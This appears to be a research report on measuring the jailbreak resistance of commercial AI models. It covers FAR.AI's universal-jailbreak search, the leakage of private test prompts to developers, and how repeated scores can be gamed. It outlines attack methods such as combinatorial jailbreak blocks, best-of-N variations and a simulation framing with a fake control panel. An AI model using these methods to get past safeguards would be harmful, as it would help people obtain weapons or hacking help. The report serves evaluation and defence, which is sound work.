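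The blocks can form more than 100 million attacks. FAR.AI used a program to draw 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer built another 500 by hand. FAR.AI tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. A jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote most of the requests. Half of the requests state a harmful intent openly, and the other half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half.

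Trying every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so FAR.AI eliminated attacks in three rounds, separately for each model and area:

1. The attack had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests, which removed attacks that had passed the first round by luck.
3. Finally, FAR.AI ran it on all 72 requests in the area. If it worked on at least 75%, it counted as a universal jailbreak.

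Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one area, and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker drawing attacks at random would therefore need about 16 tries to find one for Grok and about 56 for Gemini. FAR.AI estimates that this would cost $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could only estimate a minimum cost, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts at more than $14,000. Finding none in 1,000 random draws means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the toolkit's attacks would pass the test. Since the toolkit has 100 million attacks, it could still contain up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks for these models.

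A skilled attacker wouldn't search at random. Of the red teamer's 500 attacks, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random attacks. The two methods gave similar rankings of where the models were weak, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and area. Random search therefore greatly underestimates what an expert can do, but it seems to be a good way to find the weakest safeguards.

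FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. It also says it deliberately held back some attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* notes that adaptive attacks are particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop working. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore benefit most from the omission. The $14,000 minimum also doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts.

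The judge's errors also favour the developers in FAR.AI's results. In a labelled sample, it wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless responses but missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. At those rates, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, below the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed about a third of successful jailbreaks, so even a perfect attack would be expected to score only about 67%.

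This weakens one of the more encouraging results. The red teamer's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but some attacks may have worked on Grok 4.5 without reaching the threshold. The judge probably misses fewer responses when an attack is very strong, since ten attacks reached the threshold on Grok 4.3.

FAR.AI's method removes only some selection bias. Every model is tested on the same attacks, and the random ones don't come from any tested model. But people share jailbreak techniques because they have worked on something, so the attacks are built from past successes. A developer that has studied public jailbreaks will do better than one that hasn't. FAR.AI accepts this because it wants to know whether developers have defended against attacks that anyone can find.

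### What the sets represent

Of these sets, only FAR.AI's 1,000 attacks are a random sample from a clearly defined collection. Evaluators can therefore estimate, with a known margin of error, what share of the toolkit's attacks would break a given model. The estimate still depends on which 67 building blocks FAR.AI included, and it covers only weapons and hacking.

MLCommons covers a wider range of harms, including hate, privacy violations and self-harm. Its results cover seven of the eight categories in its classification of single-message jailbreaks, because the one attack it left out was the only one in the eighth. But there are only eleven attacks across the seven categories, so most can have only one or two. A system that resists the only encoding attack in the set may still be vulnerable to a different encoding.

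Competition attacks are probably the closest to what skilled people would try, and they include tricks that no classification had included. But they reflect the participants, models and prizes of a particular month. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, criticises static benchmarks because their attacks don't adapt. The same is true of competition attacks once an evaluator has turned them into a fixed set. Zou also reports that 15 to 50% of the attacks also work on other models, so many will fail on a new model even if its safeguards are no better.

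None of these methods estimates how often real attempts at misuse succeed. That would require a sample of what malicious users send, and the companies that run the models hold most of that data.

The difference between the average attack and the best one probably explains much of the disagreement over DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MLCommons averages over eleven attacks, so a system can get a low unsafe-response rate even if one of them works nearly every time. In FAR.AI's stress test, one old public jailbreak was enough. An attacker can pick the best attack available, so for the most dangerous kinds of help, the highest success rate in a private set is more informative than the average. MLCommons doesn't publish results for individual attacks on individual systems, so readers can't tell whether any of the eleven reliably broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

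## How the prompts themselves reach developers

Most leading AI systems run only on servers owned by the developer or a cloud company, so evaluators have to send their secret prompts there to test one. Developers can also learn about a private set from its scores, and a thief could steal it from the evaluator, but neither is necessary if the evaluator sends the developer the prompts.

### Where copies can remain

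When an evaluator sends a commercial model a disguised request for nerve agent instructions, the developer's servers may first put the text in a cache, a temporary store that speeds up later requests. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* gives a 24-hour limit for this copy. If the evaluator sends thousands of prompts as a single job, the servers must also store them until the evaluator collects the answers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives 29 days for such batches.

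An automatic classifier also checks the prompt and answer for signs of misuse. The developer may log both for about a month to look for patterns across many requests. If something looks suspicious, the developer may keep the exchange longer, and an employee may read it.

The test prompts could also end up in training data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all promise business customers not to train on their data without permission. But an employee who reads a new jailbreak in a log could learn the technique and block it without training a model. Google allows its staff to read logged prompts only to check whether a customer broke the rules, but outsiders cannot verify that staff follow this limit.

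Buying access through a cloud company adds another place where copies of the prompts can remain, and it may not keep them from the developer. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that prompts sent to its newest models through Google's cloud stay in that cloud. But according to Google, customers must agree to share the retained data with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5 there.

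The prompts can also reach companies whose products the evaluator isn't testing. After Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to label the strategies in all 67,634 attacks that participants had submitted for judging, many of which were aimed at other companies' models. The team also reran its reusable attack set on 15 models from different developers. Whether those developers kept copies depends on the terms under which the team used their models. Using a commercial model as the judge can also expose the prompts to its developer, because the judge normally receives the prompt along with the response.

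### The tests that researchers gave OpenAI

In ChatGPT's first year, researchers exposed a large amount of test data to OpenAI by using the product. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) looked for papers from November 2022 to October 2023 that had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Of the 255 papers they found, 212 had run real evaluations. They checked how each team had accessed the model. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website, but not on data sent through its API, the interface for software.

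Ninety of the 212 papers (42%) had used the website. Together they had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, including more than 95% of the samples in just over half of those datasets. They had also exposed between 50% and 95% of each of two datasets on AI safety and ethics. Users could ask OpenAI not to train on their conversations, but Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of the teams had done so.

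Most of these papers date from before March 2023, when OpenAI opened the ChatGPT API. Some teams kept using the website until September, often because it was free.

An unpublished test still reaches the developer if the evaluator types it into the developer's product. Researchers had written some of the exposed datasets for a single study and never published them, so OpenAI may have been the only other organisation with a copy.

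Balloccu and colleagues argue that text from users is harder to remove from training data than text from websites. Researchers wrap test questions in instructions, shorten them or reword them, so a search for the original question may miss the altered version. The instructions may also make the text more useful for training, because they explain the task. Both points apply more strongly to jailbreaks, which people write to disguise the original request.

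The 4.7 million figure measures exposure, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the data it used for training. Balloccu and colleagues assumed that a team had used a whole dataset unless its paper mentioned sampling, which may have inflated the total. But they could count only experiments that researchers wrote up.

### What zero-retention contracts leave out

Evaluators today usually protect their prompts with a zero-retention contract, in which the developer promises not to store prompts or answers after responding. Most of these contracts make an exception for suspected misuse. That exception matters far more to a jailbreak evaluator than to a bank or a hospital, because the developer's classifiers are designed to detect the kind of text the evaluator sends.

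Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the company's ordinary data retention limits. The table compares them with the other two companies' terms as of late November and early December 2026.

| Service | Ordinary business customers | Customers with zero retention or an exemption | Flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deletes prompts and answers within 30 days | No storage after the answer, but normally not available for the newest models | May keep them for up to 2 years, even under zero retention |
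| OpenAI | Logs prompts and answers for up to 30 days | No prompts or answers in the abuse logs | Can keep and read them if it has given the customer written notice |
| Google Cloud, for most of its own models | May log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days | No such logging by default for customers with a Cloud Master Agreement | Staff may read the logged prompts |

Anthropic's exception is the broadest of the three, but it may not cover some of the most valuable prompts, because a jailbreak that gets past every classifier isn't flagged, and one that a classifier recognises is probably less useful as a test. The evaluator can't rely on this, because a prompt that looks harmless alone may look suspicious next to a thousand similar ones. Anthropic says it wants to detect best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, and an evaluator testing ten disguises of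 each request produces much the same pattern.

Anthropic also says this kind of detection is why it has a stricter rule for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, it has kept prompts and answers for 30 days on what it calls Covered Models, which now include Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary zero-retention option for the Fable models, but only for eligible customers' "own internal business applications", which doesn't obviously cover a jailbreak test of Anthropic's product.

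OpenAI's exception is narrower. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for specific models to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it must first notify the customer in writing. The evaluator could then stop the test before sending more prompts. OpenAI also excludes some services from zero retention, including batch jobs and its own tool for running evaluations. Both store their data until the customer deletes it.

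Google's terms depend on which service the evaluator uses. Under the terms in force in February 2026, Google's *Abuse monitoring* set a 55-day retention period for all prompts and outputs on the Gemini API for developers, a separate service from Google Cloud. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes another set of logs, which belong to the customer. In projects created since 26 October 2026, these logs are on unless the owner turns them off. An evaluator could easily negotiate one contract and then run the test through a service that the contract doesn't cover.

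Anthropic and OpenAI have started to offer a compromise that would suit evaluators better. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing. Customers keep the stored prompts on their own infrastructure, automated systems search them for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which sends the alerts to the customer and doesn't require review by Anthropic's staff.

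With either system, an evaluator could test the newest models without leaving a month of prompts on the developer's servers. The model and the classifiers would still have to process the prompts, so the evaluator would depend on the developer to run the system as described. Anthropic's published terms do not make clear whether its two-year exception for flagged prompts applies to the new system.

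### A named account or an anonymous one

An evaluator can't get zero retention anonymously, because Anthropic approves each organisation separately and OpenAI also requires approval. The developer therefore knows which account belongs to the evaluator and could treat it differently, for example by applying stricter filters to it alone. The evaluator would then report a lower attack success rate than attackers would achieve from ordinary accounts.

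An anonymous account avoids this problem and gets the same product as everyone else, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. But the developer logs the account's prompts under its ordinary terms, and may suspend the account partway through the test after a long series of jailbreak attempts. The developer may also work out that the account belongs to an evaluator, since ordinary customers rarely send hundreds of disguised requests for weapons instructions within a few hours.

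The evaluator could use both accounts without exposing the whole set. It would run the private set through the named account and run a batch of prompts it no longer needs through both. If the named account gets noticeably fewer harmful answers to the prompts run through both, the developer may be treating it differently.

With a small batch, this check can detect only large differences. If the true success rates were 15% on the anonymous account and 5% on the named one, the evaluator would need about 140 attempts on each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The evaluator would also have to run both tests at the same time, because developers often update their products.

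### Fixing a hole uses up the test

Sometimes an evaluator gives the prompts to a developer on purpose. A working jailbreak exploits a vulnerability in a product that people are using, and the developer can fix it much faster with the exact prompt. But after the fix, that prompt is of little use for predicting how the product would handle a new attack.

Suppose 20 of the 100 attacks in a private set work, and the evaluator gives all 20 to the developer, who blocks exactly those. The success rate on the next run is 0%, even if new attacks of the same kind work as often as before.

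The evaluator could instead divide the set at random into two halves and disclose the working attacks from only one. Suppose each half has 50 attacks, 10 of which work. The developer fixes the 10 it has seen, and in the next run 6 of the 10 hidden ones still work. The success rate is then 6% for the whole set but 12% for the hidden half, and the 12% is the better estimate of how the product would handle similar new attacks. Apollo Research did something similar when it showed Anthropic's engineers some attacks the classifier had missed and retested it on others.

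An evaluator that withholds its prompts to get a better estimate knowingly leaves vulnerabilities open. That may be acceptable for a jailbreak that produces insults, but it's hard to defend for one that reliably gives useful help with a biological weapon. In that case, the evaluator should probably disclose the prompt to the developer and write a new one.

The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had to make this choice for thousands of attacks at once. According to Dziemian and colleagues, they gave different groups different amounts of the data:

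- The public got the complete test kit without the attack texts, along with 95 attacks that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on none of the closed models.
- Each AI company that took part got the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models.
- The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got everything.
- Anyone else can ask the organisers to run the full reusable set on a model.

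Publishing the 95 attacks did little to weaken the organisers' testing of closed models, because none of the attacks worked on those models. The attacks show outsiders what a successful attack looks like, but they can now also be used against anyone who runs an agent on a downloaded copy of Qwen.

The companies got a much more useful part of the set. Anthropic, for instance, would have received the attacks taken from Claude Opus 4.5 and from Qwen, which together make up 12% of the full set. Anthropic's true share is higher, because the competition included two more of its models and other open-weight models. If a later Claude model does better on the full set, part of the improvement may come from fixes for attacks that Anthropic has seen.

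Leaving out the disclosed attacks would remove that advantage but leave a weak test, because the attacks that could be most informative about the next Opus are the ones Anthropic has. Attacks taken from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 only 1 to 5% of the time. Apart from Opus's own attacks, only those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, worked more than 10% of the time.

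The sharing rule also leaves known weaknesses in other companies' products. The attacks that broke Opus 4.5 also worked well on every other model, but under this rule OpenAI didn't receive them. Sharing them with every company would have made more products safer, but the set would have lost some of its best attacks. The organisers did publish short descriptions of attack templates that work widely. The most common one presents the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. A developer could write its own examples from that description, so publishing an outline of a technique can also make part of a test less useful.

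The government institutes can use the data for their own tests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the agency plans to use the competition data, including participants' strategies, to improve its security measurements. The agency will need to track which company has received which attacks. Otherwise, a company might do well on a government test partly because it already has some of the prompts.

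### Keeping the prompts off the developer's servers

If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can download the model and run the test on its own machines, so the developer doesn't see the prompts. MLCommons got part of this benefit by testing only open-weight models, but it used a hosting service, which had to receive the prompts.

A local test runs on a downloaded copy of the model, which doesn't include the filters that developers often put around the version on their own websites. The result is the right one for judging what an attacker could do with the public weights, but it may make the hosted product look less safe than it is.

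For closed models, an evaluator can at least limit how much of the set each test exposes. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, does this by dividing its evaluation puzzles into three tiers. ARC-AGI-2, which it released in 2025, has 120 puzzles in each:

- Anyone can read the public puzzles and practise on them.
- ARC Prize uses the semi-private puzzles to test commercial models through their APIs, and accepts that some companies may have seen them as a result.
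- It reserves the private puzzles for a competition in which entrants hand over their programs, which then run without an internet connection.

If the semi-private puzzles leak through a commercial model, the private ones are still secret. But the private puzzles can't be used to test a model that exists only on its developer's servers. A jailbreak evaluator that copied this system would have to test most leading products with semi-private prompts. It could keep its most dangerous new attacks for models it can run itself, but then it wouldn't know whether they work on the most widely used products.

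The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, avoids this problem in its face recognition tests by requiring developers to submit their software as a compiled program, which computers can run but people can't easily read. NIST runs the program on its own computers against photographs that it doesn't release, such as police mugshots and visa photos, and publishes the error rates. Each developer can generally submit only one program every four months, so nobody can submit a hundred versions and keep the one with the best score.

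This arrangement would protect jailbreak prompts very well, but the companies would have to accept it. A face recognition program can run on an ordinary server, but a leading language model needs a cluster of expensive chips, and its weights are among its developer's most valuable assets. The institute would also need the filters and other software around the model to test what customers actually use. A law could require companies to hand all this over, but the institute would then have to guard the weights as well as the prompts.

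### Hiding the prompts and the model from each other

Secure hardware and cryptography can let the test run without the evaluator sharing its prompts or the developer sharing its model. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built a system that supports both methods, along with simpler arrangements in which everyone trusts the model's owner, the test's owner or a third party.

The hardware method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test of this kind, which works roughly as follows:

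1. The sealed environment starts a program that both sides have approved and creates an encryption key.
2. The chip signs a statement of which program is running. Both sides check the signature before they send anything.
3. The developer encrypts the model and the evaluator encrypts the prompts, so that only the sealed environment can read them.
4. The environment runs the prompts through the model, scores the answers and releases a single overall result.

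The cryptographic method, called secure multi-party computation, lets the developer's and evaluator's machines calculate the model's answers together without a sealed computer. The machines exchange scrambled messages, and neither side sees the other's data. The version in TRUCE requires both sides to know the model's architecture, meaning its structure without the weights, and assumes that both run the agreed program faithfully.

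Rajore and colleagues timed each method using Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and a public test of 5,153 items. The last column is the time per item multiplied by the number of items.

| Method | Time per item | Data exchanged for the whole test | Time for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party, no special protection | 0.0530 seconds | 26 GB | 4.6 minutes |
| Secure hardware | 0.0535 seconds | 26 GB | 4.6 minutes |
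| Cryptography | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 GB | 17.6 hours |

Secure hardware added only about 1% to the running time, because the GPU (the chip that normally runs AI models) had a built-in secure mode. Cryptography made the test about 230 times slower and sent about 39 GB between the two machines for each item. That may be practical for a few hundred short prompts to a small model, but leading models are far larger and their answers are often much longer.

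Schnabl and colleagues got much worse results for secure hardware because they used a system without a GPU. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests through a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. The sealed environment cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They report 21.7 times, but that matches the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU.

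A jailbreak test of 240 attempts with 1,000 tokens each would cost about $14 instead of 29 cents. Speed is a bigger problem. The test would take 36 hours at the 1.84 tokens per second they measured, compared with 20 minutes on the GPU. They expect a version with a secure GPU to cost only about five times as much as ordinary processing.

So money is probably not the main obstacle. The judge would also have to run inside the sealed environment, because a harmful answer often reveals what the prompt asked for. If the environment releases only an overall score, the evaluator can't read the answers to look for the judge's mistakes. The two sides could agree to release the answers to the evaluator alone, but the developer might object to handing over a collection of dangerous outputs.

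Both sides also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's, so an evaluator using the same hardware for a secret test of Amazon's Nova models would have to trust the company it was testing. They suggest running the same test on hardware from several companies, so that people can choose which result to believe. But each additional system holds another copy of the prompts and the weights, and a flaw in any one system could expose both.

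So far, people have mostly tried these methods with material that wasn't secret. Rajore et al. and Schnabl et al. used public models and public tests, as did the trial with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, which used technology from the nonprofit OpenMined. These trials show that the procedure works on small models. A jailbreak test of a commercial product would also have to include the product's filters, some of which are separate models that the developer updates often. After each update, both sides would have to approve the new version before the evaluator could run the prompts again.

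## What a developer learns from repeated scores

Even if an evaluator leaks none of its prompts and tells a developer only the attack success rate, a developer that can order many tests can use that number to improve its score without making its product safer. It can test several versions and release the one that scored best, or it can change the product after each test and keep the changes that improved the score.

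### Picking the best of many versions

A private set is only a sample of the attacks that an evaluator could have written, so the measured success rate differs from the true one by chance. The typical size of that difference is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the true success rate and n is the number of independent prompts. With a true rate of 10% and 264 prompts, the number of seed prompts in the MLCommons jailbreak test, the standard error is 1.85 percentage points.

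Now suppose a developer submits 20 versions that all have a true rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard errors below the true rate on average:

10% − 1.87 × 1.85% ≈ 6.5%

The developer can then advertise a rate of 6.5% for a product that fails 10% of the time. Larger sets reduce the problem a great deal:

| Independent prompts | Standard error | Expected best score of 20 equal versions |
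|---|---|---|
| 264 | 1.85 points | 6.5% |
| 2,679 (the size of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's set) | 0.58 points | 8.9% |
| 12,000 (the size of AILuminate's official set) | 0.27 points | 9.5% |

Real versions of one product tend to fail on the same prompts, so their errors are correlated. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the effect, making the best score on 264 prompts about 8.3%. On the other hand, real sets contain many near-copies of the same attack, so they have fewer independent prompts than total prompts.

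If some versions really are safer, picking the one with the best score partly selects for safety. Suppose the true rates of the 20 versions average 10% and vary as much as the chance errors on 264 prompts do. The best-scoring version would then score about 5.1% and have a true rate of about 7.6%. The developer would have found a better product, but the measured improvement would be about twice the real one.

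### Meta's 27 private versions

The best-documented case of this practice comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The company Arena uses the votes to rate the models. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that from January to March 2025, Meta had 27 anonymous models on Arena, just before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta had 43 when models on a separate leaderboard for image-handling models were included. Companies didn't have to release these versions or let Arena publish their scores.

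Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of the private versions, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained. They ran simulations instead, but reported the results inconsistently. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. More versions should produce a larger gain, so these figures can't both describe the same simulation.

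In its reply, Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of random variation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of contests instead of 50%, which is small but can change a model's rank when the leading models have similar scores.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but the objection stands because a company can benefit from noise by keeping the higher of two ratings. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, and part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

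Both sides had a stake in the argument, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its main product. Arena first stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison found this disappointing, because companies could still test dozens of models, release the highest scorer and not disclose the rest.

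Arena's best argument is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release. These new votes played no part in the company's choice of which version to release, so the effect of luck fades as they accumulate. Under the policy Arena updated in April 2026, companies may still test several versions in private, but Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes.

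A fixed private attack set has no such correction. If the evaluator tests the chosen version again, it uses the same prompts, so a version that scored well on them by chance will score well again.

The Arena case also differs from a sealed jailbreak test because companies received the text of users' questions. When Singh and colleagues went from one private version to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also found that training on Arena data raised a small model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a related test of 500 questions. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the gain may not carry over to the leaderboard. An evaluator that keeps its prompts secret only has to worry about the selection effect and what a developer does with the scores.

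### Changing the product after each score

A developer that uses past scores to choose its next changes can do much better than one that submits versions until one scores well by chance. Suppose it writes 100 filter rules, each of which blocks some jailbreaks and lets others through, with no net effect on attacks in general. By chance, about half of the rules will lower the success rate on this test set. If the developer combines those rules, their small effects add up, and the score improves far more than it would with any single rule.

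Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by the equivalent of a coin flip, so no program could predict the labels correctly more than 50% of the time. They kept the attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a simple program. It appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on the test set.

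*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on public competitions in which a contestant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the resulting score grows at least in proportion to √(k ÷ n) for k submissions and n questions, much faster than the error from picking the best version. Going from 10 tests to 1,000 roughly doubles the benefit of picking the best version, but it can multiply the benefit of this attack by ten.

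The attack is harder on a private jailbreak set than in a machine learning competition. A contestant normally sees the questions and only has to guess the answers, so random guessing is easy. A developer being tested on jailbreaks doesn't see the prompts and has to build a working product for each attempt. The developer can still vary filter settings easily, though, and doesn't need to know which prompts a setting affected.

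### Giving less away in each answer

One defence is to tell developers less. Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, a test set that answers questions through a program called Thresholdout. An evaluator with a practice set and a secret set could use it roughly as follows:

1. The developer submits a version of its product.
2. The program compares the version's success rates on the practice and secret sets.
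3. If they differ by less than a threshold, the program reports the practice rate. The developer already knew that number, so it learns only that the two rates are close.
4. If they differ by more, the program reports the secret rate with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold so that a developer can't work out the secret rate by looking for the exact point where the answer changes.

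Dwork and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until the developer has overfitted to the practice data B times. For m questions, the secret set needs a size of

n = O(ln(m ÷ β) ÷ τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m ÷ β) ÷ τ))}

where O hides a constant. The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so a developer can ask an enormous number as long as its practice results usually hold up.

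The hidden constant is so large that the theorem, as published, requires about 4.5 million prompts for 20 questions, an accuracy of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one. An evaluator with 12,000 prompts therefore couldn't claim the mathematical guarantee. The method can still work with far fewer prompts than the theorem requires. In the random-data experiment, Dwork and colleagues used settings weaker than their proof requires, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63% result.

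Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method for leaderboards, called the Ladder. It publishes a new score only if the score beats the same team's previous best by more than a fixed step, and otherwise repeats that previous best. The developer can't learn from small fluctuations because it never sees them.

"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" defines leaderboard error as the largest gap at any point between the displayed score and the true score of the team's best submission so far. With a suitable threshold for how much a submission must improve to change the displayed score, the Ladder keeps this error to O((log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)) with high probability, where n is the number of hidden answers, however the team chooses its k submissions. The paper also includes a proof that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k ÷ n). When a version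 of the paper's voting attack was run against a leaderboard based on 4,000 hidden answers, ordinary scores quickly became misleading, while the Ladder's stayed close to the truth.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small, which is a concern for a set of a few hundred jailbreaks. A team can also get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of samples needed to keep the same accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company with several subsidiaries or business partners could have the same advantage.

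### How much a grade reveals

AILuminate publishes one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", which reveals much less than an exact percentage would. A method that Dwork and colleagues describe can be used to put an upper limit on how far a developer could exploit the grade.

1. Take a product that the developer chose before seeing any grades. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the probability that its measured rate differs from its true rate by more than e is at most 2 × exp(−2ne²).
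2. After k tests, the developer has seen one of at most 5ᵏ possible sequences of grades. Each sequence leads it to one final product, so there are at most 5ᵏ products it could end up with.
3. The probability that the measured rate of *any* of these products is wrong by more than e is therefore at most 5ᵏ × 2 × exp(−2ne²).
4. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability d and solving for e gives:

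e = √((k ln 5 + ln(2 ÷ d)) ÷ 2n)

After 20 tests, the error is at most about 3.9 percentage points with 12,000 prompts and 26 points with 264, allowing a 5% chance that it exceeds the limit. Without any earlier tests, the limits would be 1.2 and 8.4 points. If the evaluator with 12,000 prompts reported exact success rates instead of grades, the same argument would give a limit of 8.9 points after 20 tests.

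These are limits on the worst case, and a typical developer would probably gain much less. The Ladder's theorem gives a similar limit, which is weaker for a few tests but hardly grows with more of them. The table uses 12,000 prompts and 95% confidence, and assumes the best step size for the Ladder:

| Tests | Largest error with five grades | Largest error with the Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.9 points | about 15 points |
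| 100 | 8.3 points | about 16 points |
| 1,000 | 26 points | about 17 points |

Grades give an evaluator a better guarantee if it strictly limits the number of tests, but the Ladder would be better if it lets developers test as often as they like.

The argument can be made sharper for very safe products. A product with a true unsafe rate of p passes all n prompts with probability at most exp(−pn). So if a product gets a perfect result after k earlier grades, its true rate is, with probability 1 − d, at most about (k ln 5 + ln(1 ÷ d)) ÷ n. With 12,000 prompts and 20 earlier grades, that limit is 0.3% at 95% confidence. AILuminate requires about 0.1% for "Excellent", and after more than five earlier grades, even a perfect result no longer guarantees a rate that low at the same confidence.

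This argument depends on two strong assumptions, that the prompts are independent random draws from the attacks the evaluator cares about and that the developer learns nothing about them except the grades. If even part of the text leaks, the limit no longer holds. The argument also covers only sampling error, not mistakes by the judge or attacks that use other techniques.

The count must also include every grade the developer sees. According to Ghosh and colleagues, AILuminate gives a grade for each of its 12 hazard categories as well as an overall grade. That makes 13 grades per test, which raises the limit on the overall error after 20 tests from 3.9 to about 13 points. A developer can also learn a little more about the same prompts from its competitors' grades. Category grades are useful to buyers, so an evaluator may well decide to provide them despite the higher limit on error, but it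 could withhold them until a product is on sale.

### Why Kaggle contestants rarely overfit

The theory describes what a determined developer could do, but the largest study of what people do in practice is much more reassuring. It examined contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into two parts, shows contestants their scores on one part during the competition, and uses the other to choose the winner. It calls these the public and private leaderboards, although contestants can't see the correct answers for either part. If contestants have overfitted to the first part, their scores will drop on the second.

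In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one with more than 35,000. They found little sign of overfitting. In the 34 competitions that measured plain accuracy, most of the average differences between the scores were within 2 points, and they were positive about as often as negative.

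Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, but Roelofs and colleagues found other likely explanations. The organisers of one hadn't divided the data at random. Another had about 4,000 test examples from only seven people, and the other three had at most a few hundred examples in one of the parts. The researchers suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, but say a reliable recommendation would need broader evidence.

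They did find hints of a problem among the best submissions. Gaps too large to be chance were more common in the top 10% than among all submissions, and least common among teams' first attempts, as one would expect if teams were adapting to the scores. But in the four largest accuracy competitions, the gaps among the top submissions were only about 1 point.

Blum and Hardt found the same when they used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboard of a Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions. The ranking was almost the same as under Kaggle's ordinary scores, because there was little overfitting to prevent. Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their old one are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

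There are exceptions. In a 2014 competition to detect the Higgs boson in particle physics data, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score. It finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth in the final ranking, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, also reports that submissions sometimes overfit to the public scores, so it uses the private ones.

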